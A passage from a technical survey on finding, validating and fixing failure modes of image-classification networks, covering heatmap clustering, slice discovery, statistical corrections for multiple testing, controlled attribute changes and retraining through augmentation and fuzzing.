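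Rotation behaves more like brightness. As described earlier, the angles at which an ImageNet picture fails can form separate ranges. Engstrom and colleagues found the same for handwritten digits and for the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

A map of one parameter can also miss failures that depend on several. Pei and colleagues tested MobileNet on ten pictures, combining smoothing, brightness changes and translation. They found more violations than the product of the numbers found for each transformation separately.

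When the failing angles of a single photograph are scattered, a tester can measure failure rates over groups of photographs instead. Suppose one dark sign fails only at 6° and 11°, and another only at 8° and 14°. No threshold separates the failing angles from the passing ones for either sign, but dark signs may still fail much more often than well-lit ones.

Engstrom and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 indicate how large such differences could be. About 75% of the pictures failed at one or more of 31 rotation angles, but only about 25% failed at a single random angle. A picture that failed somewhere therefore failed at about a third of the angles on average (this includes pictures that the network misread before any rotation). Failures this frequent can be compared between groups, even when nobody can predict the exact angles.

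A failure map for groups has a rate in each cell. This invented one uses 200 different photographs per cell, each at a random angle within the band:

| Rotation | Dark | Normal light | Direct sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15° to −5° | 6% | 2% | 9% |
| −5° to 5° | 4% | 1% | 7% |
| 5° to 15° | 22% | 3% | 10% |

The 95% interval is about 16% to 28% for the 22%, and about 3% to 9% for the 6% at the top of the same column. Dark signs that lean to the right therefore fail more often than dark signs that lean to the left. The map doesn't predict whether a particular dark sign will fail at 9°, but a developer can use it to decide which photographs to collect.

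### Clustering failures by heatmap

Someone has to choose the attributes used in error tables and maps. The test sets the rotation, and a program can calculate a photograph's brightness, but nobody may have thought to record whether an eyelid covers the pupil. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) describe HUDD, a method that groups failures without named attributes. They developed it with IEE, which makes sensors for monitoring drivers.

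HUDD starts from the idea that a network that fails on two images for the same reason probably relied on similar features in both. It has four steps:

1. For each failing image, calculate how much every neuron contributed to the network's output. The result is a heatmap, and HUDD makes one for each layer of the network.
2. Measure the distance between every pair of heatmaps from the same layer.
3. Group the images whose heatmaps are close together.
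4. Let engineers look at a few images from each group and work out what they have in common.

The first step uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output. The output's score is its relevance, and each neuron's relevance is divided among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σₗ (zᵢₗ / Σₖ zₖₗ) · Rₗ

Here Rᵢ is the relevance of neuron i in the lower layer, Rₗ is the relevance of neuron l in the layer above, and zᵢₗ is the contribution of i to l. In a simple layer, the contribution is the activity of i times the connection strength, and the formula ignores negative connections. If a neuron with a relevance of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two neurons, their relevances are 4 and 2.

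For the second step, HUDD rescales the values in each layer to run from 0 to 1 and measures the Euclidean distance between heatmaps. Fahmy and colleagues use the internal layers because they respond less to irrelevant details such as the background.

The clustering starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least variation within groups. HUDD chooses the number of groups beyond which further splitting would hardly make them tighter. It then compares the results for different layers and keeps the layer with the tightest groups.

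Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks. The failures are ordinary errors on test images, without a declared transformation. The fourth column assumes that an engineer looks at five images per group.

| Task | Failing images | Groups | Share of failures to inspect | Groups with a plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% | 13 of 15 |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.8% | 8 of 14 |
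| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Points on a face | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% | not tested |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% | not tested |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% | not tested |

(For gaze direction, the paper counts 16 groups in one place and 15 in another.)

The last column depends on simulator settings. Simulators produced the images for the first four tasks, so the researchers could look up the settings behind each image, such as the angle of the head. They first listed values likely to cause failures, such as a head turned fully to one side. They counted a group as having a plausible cause if one of these settings varied at least 50% less within the group than among all the failures, and its average in the group was close to a listed value.

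Most of the groups that did not meet this standard also shared a visible feature. Two groups of head images showed white teeth, which were not visible in the training images. Several groups of eye images showed narrow, almond-shaped eyes, which the simulator had no setting for. An error table built from the simulator's settings would not have shown either feature.

The traffic-sign and eyeglasses networks used real photographs, which have no simulator settings. The reduction from 2,317 sign errors to 20 groups therefore shows how much inspection HUDD could save, but not whether each group has a single cause. Fahmy and colleagues also did not measure how long engineers take to interpret the groups.

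The gaze groups show that failures with different causes need different remedies. In one group, the eye looked straight ahead, but none of the network's eight labels meant "middle centre". More training images can't fix this, because every available answer is wrong. In two other groups, the gaze lay close to the boundary between two labels. Errors there are easy to explain and may do little harm, since gazes at 67° and 68° look almost identical but have different correct labels.

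HUDD groups only the failures, so, like an error table without passes, it can't show whether failures are unusually common among images that fit a group's description. For example, all the images in a group may lie near a label boundary, but the network may classify most images near that boundary correctly. To find out, a tester would have to collect new images that match the description and measure the failure rate.

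### Searching an embedding space

Slice discovery avoids this weakness by searching through passes and failures together. A slice is a group of inputs that share an attribute, and a slice on which the network does badly counts here as a failure mode. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how networks that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays can learn to rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment. Those networks tend to miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain. Hospitals may not record whether an X-ray shows a drain, so an error table might have no column for it.

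The Domino method has three steps: embed, slice and describe. It needs the network's answers and the correct labels, but not access to the network's internal calculations.

Domino first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers like those used for image search. For natural photographs, it uses CLIP, a separate model trained on captioned images. CLIP also embeds phrases, placing each phrase close to the images it describes.

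The second step looks for groups of images that resemble each other and also have similar labels and similar answers from the network. It uses a mixture model, which treats each image as a random draw from one of several groups. For an image with embedding z, correct label y and network output ŷ, the fit to group j is:

P(group j) · P(z | group j) · P(y | group j)^γ · P(ŷ | group j)^γ

A program adjusts the groups until they fit the whole dataset as well as possible. γ sets how much the labels and answers count. With γ = 0, the last two terms equal 1, so the method groups images by appearance alone. A larger γ favours groups in which the network makes the same kind of error, even if the images look less alike.

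The third step describes the group in words. Domino averages the embeddings in the group and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, which leaves what distinguishes the group from that class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. For example, if a bird detector wrongly reports birds in pictures of empty sky, subtracting the average embedding of pictures without a bird should leave something close to the embedding of "sky".

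To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases in which they already knew a group on which the network did badly. The cases cover photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The group was weak for one of three reasons:

- It was rare in the training data.
- The class usually appeared together with something else, as birds do with sky.
- Some of its training labels were wrong.

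Domino found the known group in only 36% of cases, even though each group was a real weakness that a person could describe. Earlier methods found the group in at most 23% of cases.

Describing the groups was similarly difficult. Domino ranks a list of thousands of phrases by how well they describe a group. For rare groups in natural photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first in 34.7% of cases and within the top ten in 57.4%. It can't name an attribute that isn't on the list.

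For trained networks on natural photographs, the results also favour embeddings from CLIP or another outside model over the tested network's own internal activity. The advantage was nearly 15 percentage points in precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked images in a discovered group that belong to the known group. A network that misreads dark signs may not represent darkness clearly, so its own activity may not group the dark signs together.

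The difference was much smaller when the network relied on something that usually accompanies the class, such as a chest drain. Eyuboglu and colleagues explain that such a network has to represent the drain to use it. HUDD also uses information from inside the network, so it may work better for such failures. However, it uses relevance instead of activity, and the study did not include it.

Domino's own grouping step also did badly on these cases, worse than a much simpler method that only sorts images by correct label and network output. But for rare groups and groups with wrong labels, Domino's average precision-at-10 was 0.639, about double that of the next-best method.

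### Naming failure modes with language models

A description such as "forest" may be correct but too broad to guide data collection. *VISLIX* (2025) criticises automatic summaries of image groups for being too general and missing finer errors. Later methods therefore ask language models for more detailed descriptions, often before forming groups.

One approach is to let a model fill in the columns of the error table. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes HiBug2, in which a vision-language model tags each object in a picture and a program searches for combinations of tags associated with errors. The number of combinations to check grows quickly, a problem Dreossi and colleagues also had. Separate tags also lose the relationships between objects. For example, the tags "bicycle", "person" and "car" don't show which object is in front of the others.

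GH-ESD, which Zhang and colleagues developed at Apple, starts from whole descriptions instead:

1. A language model reads a short account of the task and suggests conditions that might cause failures, such as "bicycle at night" or "bicycle lying on the ground".
2. A vision-language model describes objects in a sample of the pictures. A language model finds recurring attributes in these descriptions, such as what covers an object, and writes further conditions.
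3. For each object and each condition, a vision-language model answers whether the condition applies.
4. A statistical test keeps the conditions under which errors become more frequent as the match gets stronger.

The third step produces a score between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. If a and b are the values that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" before choosing its answer, the score is:

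score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With equal values, the score is 0.5. The fourth step uses only objects with a score above 0.5. It sorts them by score, moves a window along the list, and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. If the steepest line has a slope above 0.2, the condition counts as a failure mode. For an error rate, a slope of 0.2 means the rate rises by 2 percentage points for each 0.1 rise in the score.

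This test does compare failures with passes, since it uses both incorrect and correct detections. But it keeps the steepest of many lines, and a window may contain as few as five objects, so one or two errors in the right place could push the slope over the limit by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version, which requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and statistical significance. In both versions, the score measures the model's confidence that the condition applies, so a higher score for "bicycle at night" doesn't necessarily mean a darker night.

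The evaluation of GH-ESD used errors by four object detectors and one segmentation network, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, on more than 12,000 pictures. Three experienced researchers defined 42 failure modes, 21 for each task, and other people spent 1,500 hours matching the errors to these modes. For object detection, an average of 7.3 of the ten objects that GH-ESD ranked highest for a failure mode belonged to it (a precision-at-10 of 0.73), compared with 6.3 for the best alternative.

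In the test data, Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the 42 failure modes with the correct answer. This let them score the methods fairly against a known list, but it removed the isolated errors that a method has to ignore in practice. The score of 0.73 is not comparable with Domino's 0.639, because the tasks and failure modes were different.

People can also help form the groups. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a program groups the errors of a model that identifies toxic comments, for example errors on comments about one demographic group. A person checks whether selected errors belong to the group, and the program learns from the answers. Selecting the errors the program was least certain about worked best. On several groups, it achieved competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the available answers. The researchers used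 groups that people had already defined, so the experiment measured how few answers a program needs to recover a known failure mode, not how often it would discover an unknown one.

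## How can one tell that a failure mode is real?

A group of photographs on which a network does badly isn't enough to establish a failure mode, even if the photographs have something in common. A program can nearly always find such a group, and a person can usually find a feature the photographs share. The high failure rate may be luck, the shared feature may not be what makes the network fail, or the pattern may not recur in new photographs.

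Believing in a failure mode that isn't real can be expensive. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that thinks its car misses stop signs in snow. The company might send out drivers to photograph more snowy roads, or delay the car's launch in snowy regions. If the network actually detects stop signs just as well in snow as in other conditions, the company has spent its effort on the wrong problem.

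### Groups that look bad by luck

Suppose a network fails on 12% of all test images, and a group of 40 images contains 12 failures, a rate of 30%. If membership of the group has nothing to do with failing, the probability of a result at least this bad is:

P(12 or more failures) = Σ C(40, i) · 0.12ⁱ · 0.88⁴⁰⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.002

The sum runs from i = 12 to i = 40, and C(40, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 40. A probability of 0.002 is strong evidence if the tester chose this one group before looking at the results. But if a program examined 200 such groups, one would expect about 200 × 0.002 = 0.4 of them to look this bad by luck. If the groups are independent, the chance that at least one looks this bad is about one in three.

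The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the permitted probability of a false result (usually 5%) by the number of groups examined. For groups of 40 images and an overall failure rate of 12%, this gives:

| Groups examined | Limit for each group | Failures needed among 40 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9 |
| 5 | 1% | 11 |
| 200 | 0.025% | 14 |

Twelve failures are therefore convincing evidence of a real failure mode if the group was chosen in advance, but not if it was the worst of 200. The number of groups must include every group the program examined, even if it reported only three. *meval* (2025), which presents a statistical toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, warns against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. It uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, a slightly less strict version of the same rule.

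For searches without a fixed number of groups, *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) uses alpha-investing, which starts with a budget of permitted error. Each test uses part of this budget, and each significant result adds to it.

Shuffling shows more directly what luck can produce. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) used it to check patterns in a language model's errors, but it works for any yes-or-no property, such as "dark". The program keeps each image's pass or fail result and shuffles the "dark" labels among the images, so the same number of images carry the label, but at random. Any link between a shuffled label and failure is due to luck. Suppose a tester has 50 real properties and makes 100 shuffled ones, and for 2 of the shuffled ones, the failure rates of images with and without the label differ by at least 20 percentage points. Luck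 alone should then produce about one such difference among the 50 real properties. If 10 of the real properties show a difference that large, about one of those 10 is probably due to luck.

### Testing on a second set of images

A tester can avoid most of this problem by forming groups on one set of images and testing them on another. If the tester examines 200 groups in the first set and tests the best five on the second, the correction only has to allow for five tests. Neither set should come from the training data. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out that networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to study.

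The second set also gives a fairer estimate of the failure rate, since a search tends to pick groups whose measured rates are high partly by chance. In one test by Repantis and colleagues, the model's error rate was higher on questions that needed a long chain of lookups, by 67 percentage points in the first half of the data and 48 in the second.

*SubROC* (2025) compares each group with 1,000 random subsets of the second set that have the same size and the same mix of classes. This prevents a group of traffic signs from looking weak merely because it contains many signs of a class that is hard for the network to classify.

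Checking a pattern on a second set does not replace correcting for multiple tests. Repantis and colleagues simulated a search of 41 properties on 115 questions, with the errors shuffled so that no real pattern existed. With a threshold set from 100 shuffled properties, the search selected at least one false pattern in 23% of runs. Requiring the pattern to recur in the second half, with a difference of at least 10 points, reduced this to 8.5%. With Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard correction for multiple tests, the rate was 4.6% before the second check and 1.4% after it.

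Dividing the data also makes real patterns easier to miss. In simulations with 150 to 160 examples, a true difference of 15 percentage points passed both stages in fewer than 10% of runs. The difference had to reach about 36 points before the procedure confirmed it in 80% of runs. A proposed failure mode may therefore be real even if it does not pass on a small second set.

The tester should also put all the frames of a sign in the same set. Suppose a car's camera took 30 frames of one dark, dirty sign, and the network misread all of them. A random division would put about 15 frames in each set, so "dark signs" would fail in both, although the evidence comes from one sign. Even with each sign's frames kept together, both sets may come from the same camera and the same town, so the tester needs photographs from elsewhere to check whether the pattern recurs there. Zhang and colleagues also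 note that statistics may not reveal a failure mode that has few examples in the test data.

### Descriptions that don't match the cause

A group can pass these tests and still have a misleading description. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A discovery method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%. Someone who sees that group could conclude that the network always fails on zebras with people.

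Counting passes as well as failures corrects this. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool meant to find every image or text that fits a written condition. The paper treats the groups that discovery methods produce as hypotheses to check.

A description with a high failure rate may still name something that only accompanies the cause. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) gives an example from Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures in which land birds usually appear against land and water birds against water. The network in this study correctly classified about 80% of the pictures of land birds on water, although researchers commonly treat that combination as a failure mode. In one group of errors, the network had also misjudged the land birds as medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds, so these failures seem to come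 from the background and the misjudged size together.

### Changing one attribute at a time

The most direct check is to change only the named attribute and measure the failure rate again. Suppose a tester darkens 200 well-lit photographs of signs, keeping them readable to people to avoid false failures. The network fails on 36 of the photographs only after darkening and on 4 only before, so the failure rate has risen by 16 percentage points. If darkness had no effect, each of these 40 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of at least 36 new failures would be less than one in ten million.

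Comparing 200 dark photographs with 200 different bright ones would be weaker evidence. Photographs taken at dusk may also be blurred, because the camera needs a longer exposure, and the blur could cause the network to fail.

Some attributes are hard to change in a photograph but easy in a rendered scene. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that renders three-dimensional objects and lets the tester control their position, background, texture and other settings. The researchers used it to test ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, and noticed that the network recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so the researchers suspected that the network relied partly on the contents.

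To test this, they filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and compared the network's answers from the same viewpoint. The answer stayed the same for all mixtures at only 20.7% of viewpoints. The network was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee. More water moved the answers towards "bucket", and more milk towards "cup" or "pill bottle".

Only the liquid changed, so it must have caused the changes in the answers. That doesn't mean that the network failed at the other 79.3% of viewpoints, since it may have switched between two wrong labels. Its accuracy on this mug was only 13.4% even in a simple pose on a white background.

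The same study shows how easily a tester could name the wrong cause. Across 408 backgrounds, the network did worst with the mug in indoor and city scenes, where mugs are common, and best in front of skies, fields and mountains. Leclerc and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so the cause is more likely clutter than the indoor setting itself. A tester who labeled the failures "indoors" would describe many of them accurately, but the network might have no trouble in a bare room.

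A rendered scene may also cause failures that a real one would not. Leclerc and colleagues therefore rebuilt some of their scenes in a real room. For each object, they chose five scenes that the network had classified correctly and five that it had not. In 85% of cases, the network was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both. If the two results were unrelated, they would match in about 50% of cases, because half of the chosen scenes were failures. Agreement tended to be lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill.

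*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) automates such experiments. A language model suggests an attribute that the network may rely on, edits or generates images to test it, and revises the suggestion if the network's scores don't fit. The researchers tried this on models they had built to depend on known attributes. Five models needed two attributes at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and the method found both attributes in four of them. Five others needed only one of two attributes, and the method found both in just one of them. The researchers think the search ended once it had found one explanation that worked. A controlled check can therefore confirm one cause and miss another.

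### How many planted failure modes do the methods find?

Researchers measure how often discovery methods succeed by planting failure modes in a network and checking which ones the methods recover. Plumb and colleagues generated pictures of simple shapes and trained networks to detect squares. They mislabeled the training pictures that contained certain combinations, such as a square with a circle, so that the networks learned to fail on them. They made 100 networks, each with one to three planted failure modes.

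A method could return up to ten groups of images per network. A group matched a planted failure mode if at least 80% of its images belonged to that failure mode, and a failure mode counted as found if its matching groups covered at least 80% of it. The researchers repeated the experiment with photographs, using 65 networks and lowering both thresholds to 50%.

| Method | Failure modes found, shapes | False groups, shapes | Failure modes found, photographs |
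|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, the researchers' own method, did best in both experiments, but on photographs it missed more than half of the planted failure modes despite the easier standard. The methods also did worse when a network had several failure modes, often because they merged two or more into one group. The low rates of false groups are less reassuring than they look because they leave out every network in which the method found nothing. The researchers also could not calculate these rates for photographs, where a network may have natural failure modes that nobody knows about.

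Newer methods score higher on some tests. Konforti and colleagues compared their method, CB-SLICE, with Domino and the tag-based method from *HiBug2* (2025). The table shows the share of images in the best-matching group that belonged to the known failure mode, first among the group's ten highest-ranked images and then in the whole group.

| Images | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
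| Birds on land or water | 62%, 24% | 25%, 25% | 83%, 76% |
| Faces | 64%, 53% | 40%, 39% | 84%, 66% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 86%, 40% | 50%, 44% | 91%, 86% |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41%, 2% | 50%, 56% | 100%, 95% |

With Domino, the ten highest-ranked images make the whole group look much better than it is. In the cats and dogs test, 86% of these images belonged to the known failure mode, compared with only 40% of the whole group.

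CB-SLICE works only on networks that first predict named attributes and then choose a label from those predictions. This gave it an advantage in the bird and digit tests, where the list of attributes included the background or colour behind a known failure mode. In practice, the attribute that matters may not be on the list. The scoring also matches each known failure mode with the group that fits it best, which a developer who doesn't already know the failure modes can't do.

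### Do people draw the right conclusions?

A group of images helps a developer only if they can understand what it means. Johnson and colleagues showed groups of images to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an image classifier did badly. The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of the classifier's errors. Each student saw 20 images from each of 12 groups, and three students judged each group.

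The researchers then looked for images that fitted each description. They found enough images (at least 15) for 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
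| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. The individual verdicts are uncertain too, because a network with 70% accuracy will score more than 20 points lower on a random sample of 15 images about 5% of the time.

Students' descriptions were not correct more often for groups that looked more uniform. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted a student's description, it was correct in 60% of cases, compared with 61% for all groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of these groups, and three different descriptions for 30%.

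These results make evaluations that rely on people's impressions less convincing. In the *HiBug2* user study, all four participants preferred the new method to its predecessor on every criterion, but the study did not check whether their conclusions were correct.

Testing descriptions only on failures can't establish a failure mode, because the descriptions might fit successes equally well. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a method for sorting the failures of AI agents and tests it on 1,244 failures. One judge used the written descriptions to assign a held-out quarter of these to groups. A second judge compared each assigned failure with an earlier member of the same group, and agreed with the assignment in 88.5% of cases. This suggests that the descriptions help to recognise similar failures, but the figure leaves out failures that matched no description.

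### When a rough group is good enough

Defenders of these methods can reply that a group doesn't have to be exact to be useful. Suppose a network fails on 5% of all signs but on 15% of those that fit a rough description. By Johnson and colleagues' standard, the description would be incorrect, because the difference is only 10 points. But a thousand new photographs that fit it would contain about 150 failures, compared with 50 in a random thousand.

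Evidence from medicine partly supports this reply. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. When the test images were grouped by recorded facts such as age, sex and the direction of the X-ray, accuracy ranged from about 80% to 95% across groups. A discovery method produced 15 groups with accuracies from 61% to 92%.

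Bissoto and colleagues could not fully explain some of these groups. Two consisted mainly of X-rays showing tubes or other devices, but the network detected 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and only 15% in the other, and nothing in the records explains the difference. The researchers suggest that medical specialists could examine such groups to find the missing attribute, so a group may be worth investigating before anyone can describe it.

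The group with the lowest accuracy, 61%, is less informative. The network had classified nearly all the X-rays in this group as showing an enlarged heart, and about 61% of them did, which explains the accuracy. Because the method uses the network's answers to form groups, it can group images that share little besides an answer, and a hospital can't collect more X-rays of that kind.

How much evidence a developer needs also depends on what they plan to do. Suppose a network fails on signs photographed at dusk because the pictures are blurred, but the developer blames the darkness. Photographing more signs at dusk would still help, because the new pictures would also be blurred. Darkening daylight photographs on a computer would not help, because it wouldn't add the blur that causes the failures.

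## How do failures become training data?

Developers can turn test results into training data with methods that range from rotating or darkening every training photograph at random to adding only pictures that fit a described failure mode, such as dark signs that lean to the right. Berghoff and colleagues proposed using the weaknesses they had found to improve the training data for their traffic-sign networks. They did not carry out this step, so the measured effects come from other networks.

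### Random transformations

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its average loss L over the training pictures. With random augmentation, the program draws a new value of c from the parameter range each time it uses a picture, and trains on the transformed picture with the original label:

minimise the average of L(f(T(x; c)), y) over all pictures x and random values of c

The developer needs no new photographs, because the network sees each existing one at many angles over the course of training.

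Engstrom and colleagues trained networks in this way, using the same range of transformations as in their tests (rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture). The table gives the share of test pictures that each network classified correctly after one random transformation, and the share it classified correctly after every one of the 775 transformations in the grid. It also includes worst-of-10 training, a stronger method described below.

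| Training | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.9% | 2.8% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 90.9% | 58.9% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 92.4% | 69.2% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation reduced the average failure rate from 39% to 9%, and many more pictures passed the grid test. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the share that passed rose even more, from 26.0% to 95.8%. On ImageNet, the same method added only 1.5 percentage points.

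On ImageNet, random augmentation raises the robustness score from 41% to 50%, but this overstates the improvement. The score rises mostly because accuracy on untouched pictures fell from 76% to 66%, and the score leaves out pictures that the network gets wrong before they are altered.

The standard networks' training already included one form of augmentation, random crops. Without the crops, the ImageNet network classified 16.5% of pictures correctly at every point in the grid, compared with 31.4% with them. A developer who measures the benefit of a new augmentation should therefore state which ones the training already included.

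Small details of the transformation matter too. Networks that Engstrom and colleagues trained on pictures with black corners did much worse when reflections filled the corners, and the reverse was also true. Networks trained with one of the two fills chosen at random for each picture did roughly as well on both kinds as the better of the specialised networks. If the property doesn't specify how the corners are filled, the training pictures should vary it.

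Training on a wider range than the property requires can help slightly. Engstrom and colleagues also trained with rotations of up to 40° and shifts of up to 13%, then tested on the original range. The grid result rose from 58.9% to 61.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.9% to 33.9% on ImageNet. Training on attacks that alter pixels freely gave little or no protection against rotations and shifts, and on MNIST it reduced the grid result from 26.0% to 1.2%.

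### Training on the worst of several transformations

Random augmentation often trains the network on transformations it already handles. If the network fails on 2% of a picture's range of transformations, ten random draws include a failure about 18% of the time, as calculated earlier. A program that trains on the worst of the ten will therefore train on a failure about nine times as often as one that trains on a single random draw.

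Worst-of-k training works as follows:

1. For each training picture, draw k random transformations from the range.
2. Calculate the network's loss on each transformed picture.
3. Train only on the one with the highest loss.

In symbols, the program tries to minimise the average of

max [L(f(T(x; c₁)), y), …, L(f(T(x; cₖ)), y)]

With k = 10, this method raised the grid result on ImageNet to 52.8%, 20 points higher than with random augmentation. The advantage was 10 points on CIFAR-10 and less than 2 on MNIST, where random augmentation had already fixed most failures.

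Worst-of-10 took about six times as long as standard training. For each picture, standard training calculates the network's output once, then works backwards once to find how to change the parameters. Worst-of-10 calculates ten outputs and works backwards once, which makes 11 steps instead of 2. Training on the worst transformation in the whole grid would require 775 outputs each time a picture was used.

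A range that is too wide does more harm with worst-of-10 than with random augmentation. If handwritten digits could be rotated far enough to turn a 6 into a 9, the network would have a high loss on those rotations, because it would correctly classify them as 9 while their label was still 6. Worst-of-10 would therefore keep selecting them for training. Widening the range to 40° improved worst-of-10 slightly on CIFAR-10, to 71.2%, but reduced the ImageNet result from 52.8% to 50.2%.

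Engstrom and colleagues improved the results further without changing the training data. They randomly rotated and shifted each test picture several times, had the network classify every version, and used the most common label. Combined with worst-of-10 training, this raised the best grid result to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. But classifying several versions of each picture takes longer, which may matter in a car.

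### Searching for better training pictures

*Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) replaced the crude search of ten random draws with a genetic search, which keeps the more useful variants of a picture and combines or alters them to make new ones. Its tool, Sensei, uses this search to choose which variant of each picture to train on.

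In tests on 15 networks and five collections of pictures, Sensei improved every network's accuracy on transformed pictures compared with the best earlier method, by 5.5% on average and 11.9% at most. The average gain is much smaller than the 20-point difference between worst-of-10 and random augmentation on ImageNet, but Sensei was compared with a stronger method.

A second version, Sensei-SA, saves time by skipping augmentation for many pictures. *FuzzAug* (2024), which applies a related idea to the training of programs that write software tests, describes the skipped examples as not interesting for the search. Skipping them cut average training time by 25%, and accuracy on transformed pictures still improved. The saving is plausible because worst-of-10 tests ten versions of every picture, even those the network classifies correctly at every angle.

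*Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, an industrial case study, also found that genetic search produced a more robust image classifier than two methods based on random draws. Developers interviewed for the study asked for augmentation that would not slow down training.

Guided search does not always beat random draws. Barbany Mayor's evolution strategy, described earlier, found fewer failures than ten random attempts. Similarly, in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that choosing failures for retraining by their loss worked about as well as choosing them at random.

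Their own method scores each failure by making several slightly altered copies of the failing picture and averaging the probability that the network gives to the same wrong answer. In one of their examples, the probabilities for three copies are 0.90, 0.11 and 0.70, which average 0.57. Another failure of the same picture scores 0.82, although the network was equally confident in both wrong answers. The higher score suggests that the network is wrong throughout the area around that failure, so correcting it should also correct others nearby.

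Training on failures with high scores improved robustness by 11% to 18% more than training on randomly chosen failures. The full search tool, Clover, achieved 48% to 100% more improvement than RobOT, a tool guided by loss. These percentages compare the sizes of the improvements, so if RobOT raised accuracy by 10 points, an advantage of 48% would mean that Clover raised it by 14.8 points.

Wang and colleagues tested small changes to individual pixels, and Clover uses gradients to find those changes. Gradients worked badly for rotations and shifts, so the results may not carry over to them. But the scoring idea doesn't need gradients. A tester could apply it to rotations by checking whether the network gives the same wrong answer at nearby angles.

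The variety of the failures also affects retraining. Vekariya and colleagues retrained networks on failures that a fuzzer had found using different methods of choosing seeds. The gains were smallest with TensorFuzz's method, which keeps choosing the same few pictures. DeepHunter's method and Equalized Sampling spread the search over more seeds, and their gains were larger and more similar. On CIFAR-100, Equalized Sampling raised accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points.

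The gain is as large as 84 points because the original network misclassified most of the pictures used to measure it. Its accuracy on them can't have been above 16%. The gain shows that retraining corrected many failures of the kind that the fuzzer produces. It can't be compared with the gains in the table above, which were measured on ordinary test pictures under random or grid-based transformations.

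### Retraining on recorded violations

The methods described so far choose transformed pictures during training or find them by fuzzing beforehand. A developer can also take the failures from a completed test, add them to the training data and retrain the network. The paper *RobOT*, which introduced the tool of that name, warns that this may not improve the network.

Pei and colleagues retrained VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with the highest error rate of the six they tested, on its own violations. They used VeriVis to find these violations under smoothing, brightness changes and translation. In one version of the experiment, the violations came from the same ten photographs they later used for testing. In the other, they came from different photographs, which is a better test because the network can't simply memorise the answers.

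Both versions reduced the number of violations on the ten test photographs, by up to 60.2%. Ten photographs and one network are too few to predict what retraining would do elsewhere. Fewer violations also may not improve the robustness score, which counts failing photographs. In the main tests, VGG-16 violated the property for an average of 56 out of 400 translations per photograph. A 60% reduction would leave about 22, and a photograph with 22 failing translations still counts as a failure.

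### The counterexample loop

Dreossi and colleagues built the search for failures and the retraining into one loop, using the picture generator and error table described earlier:

1. A sampler chooses the settings for a picture.
2. The generator draws the picture and supplies the correct boxes for the cars.
3. The network looks for the cars. If it fails, the program keeps the picture and adds its settings to the error table.
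4. The program repeats these steps until it has enough failures.
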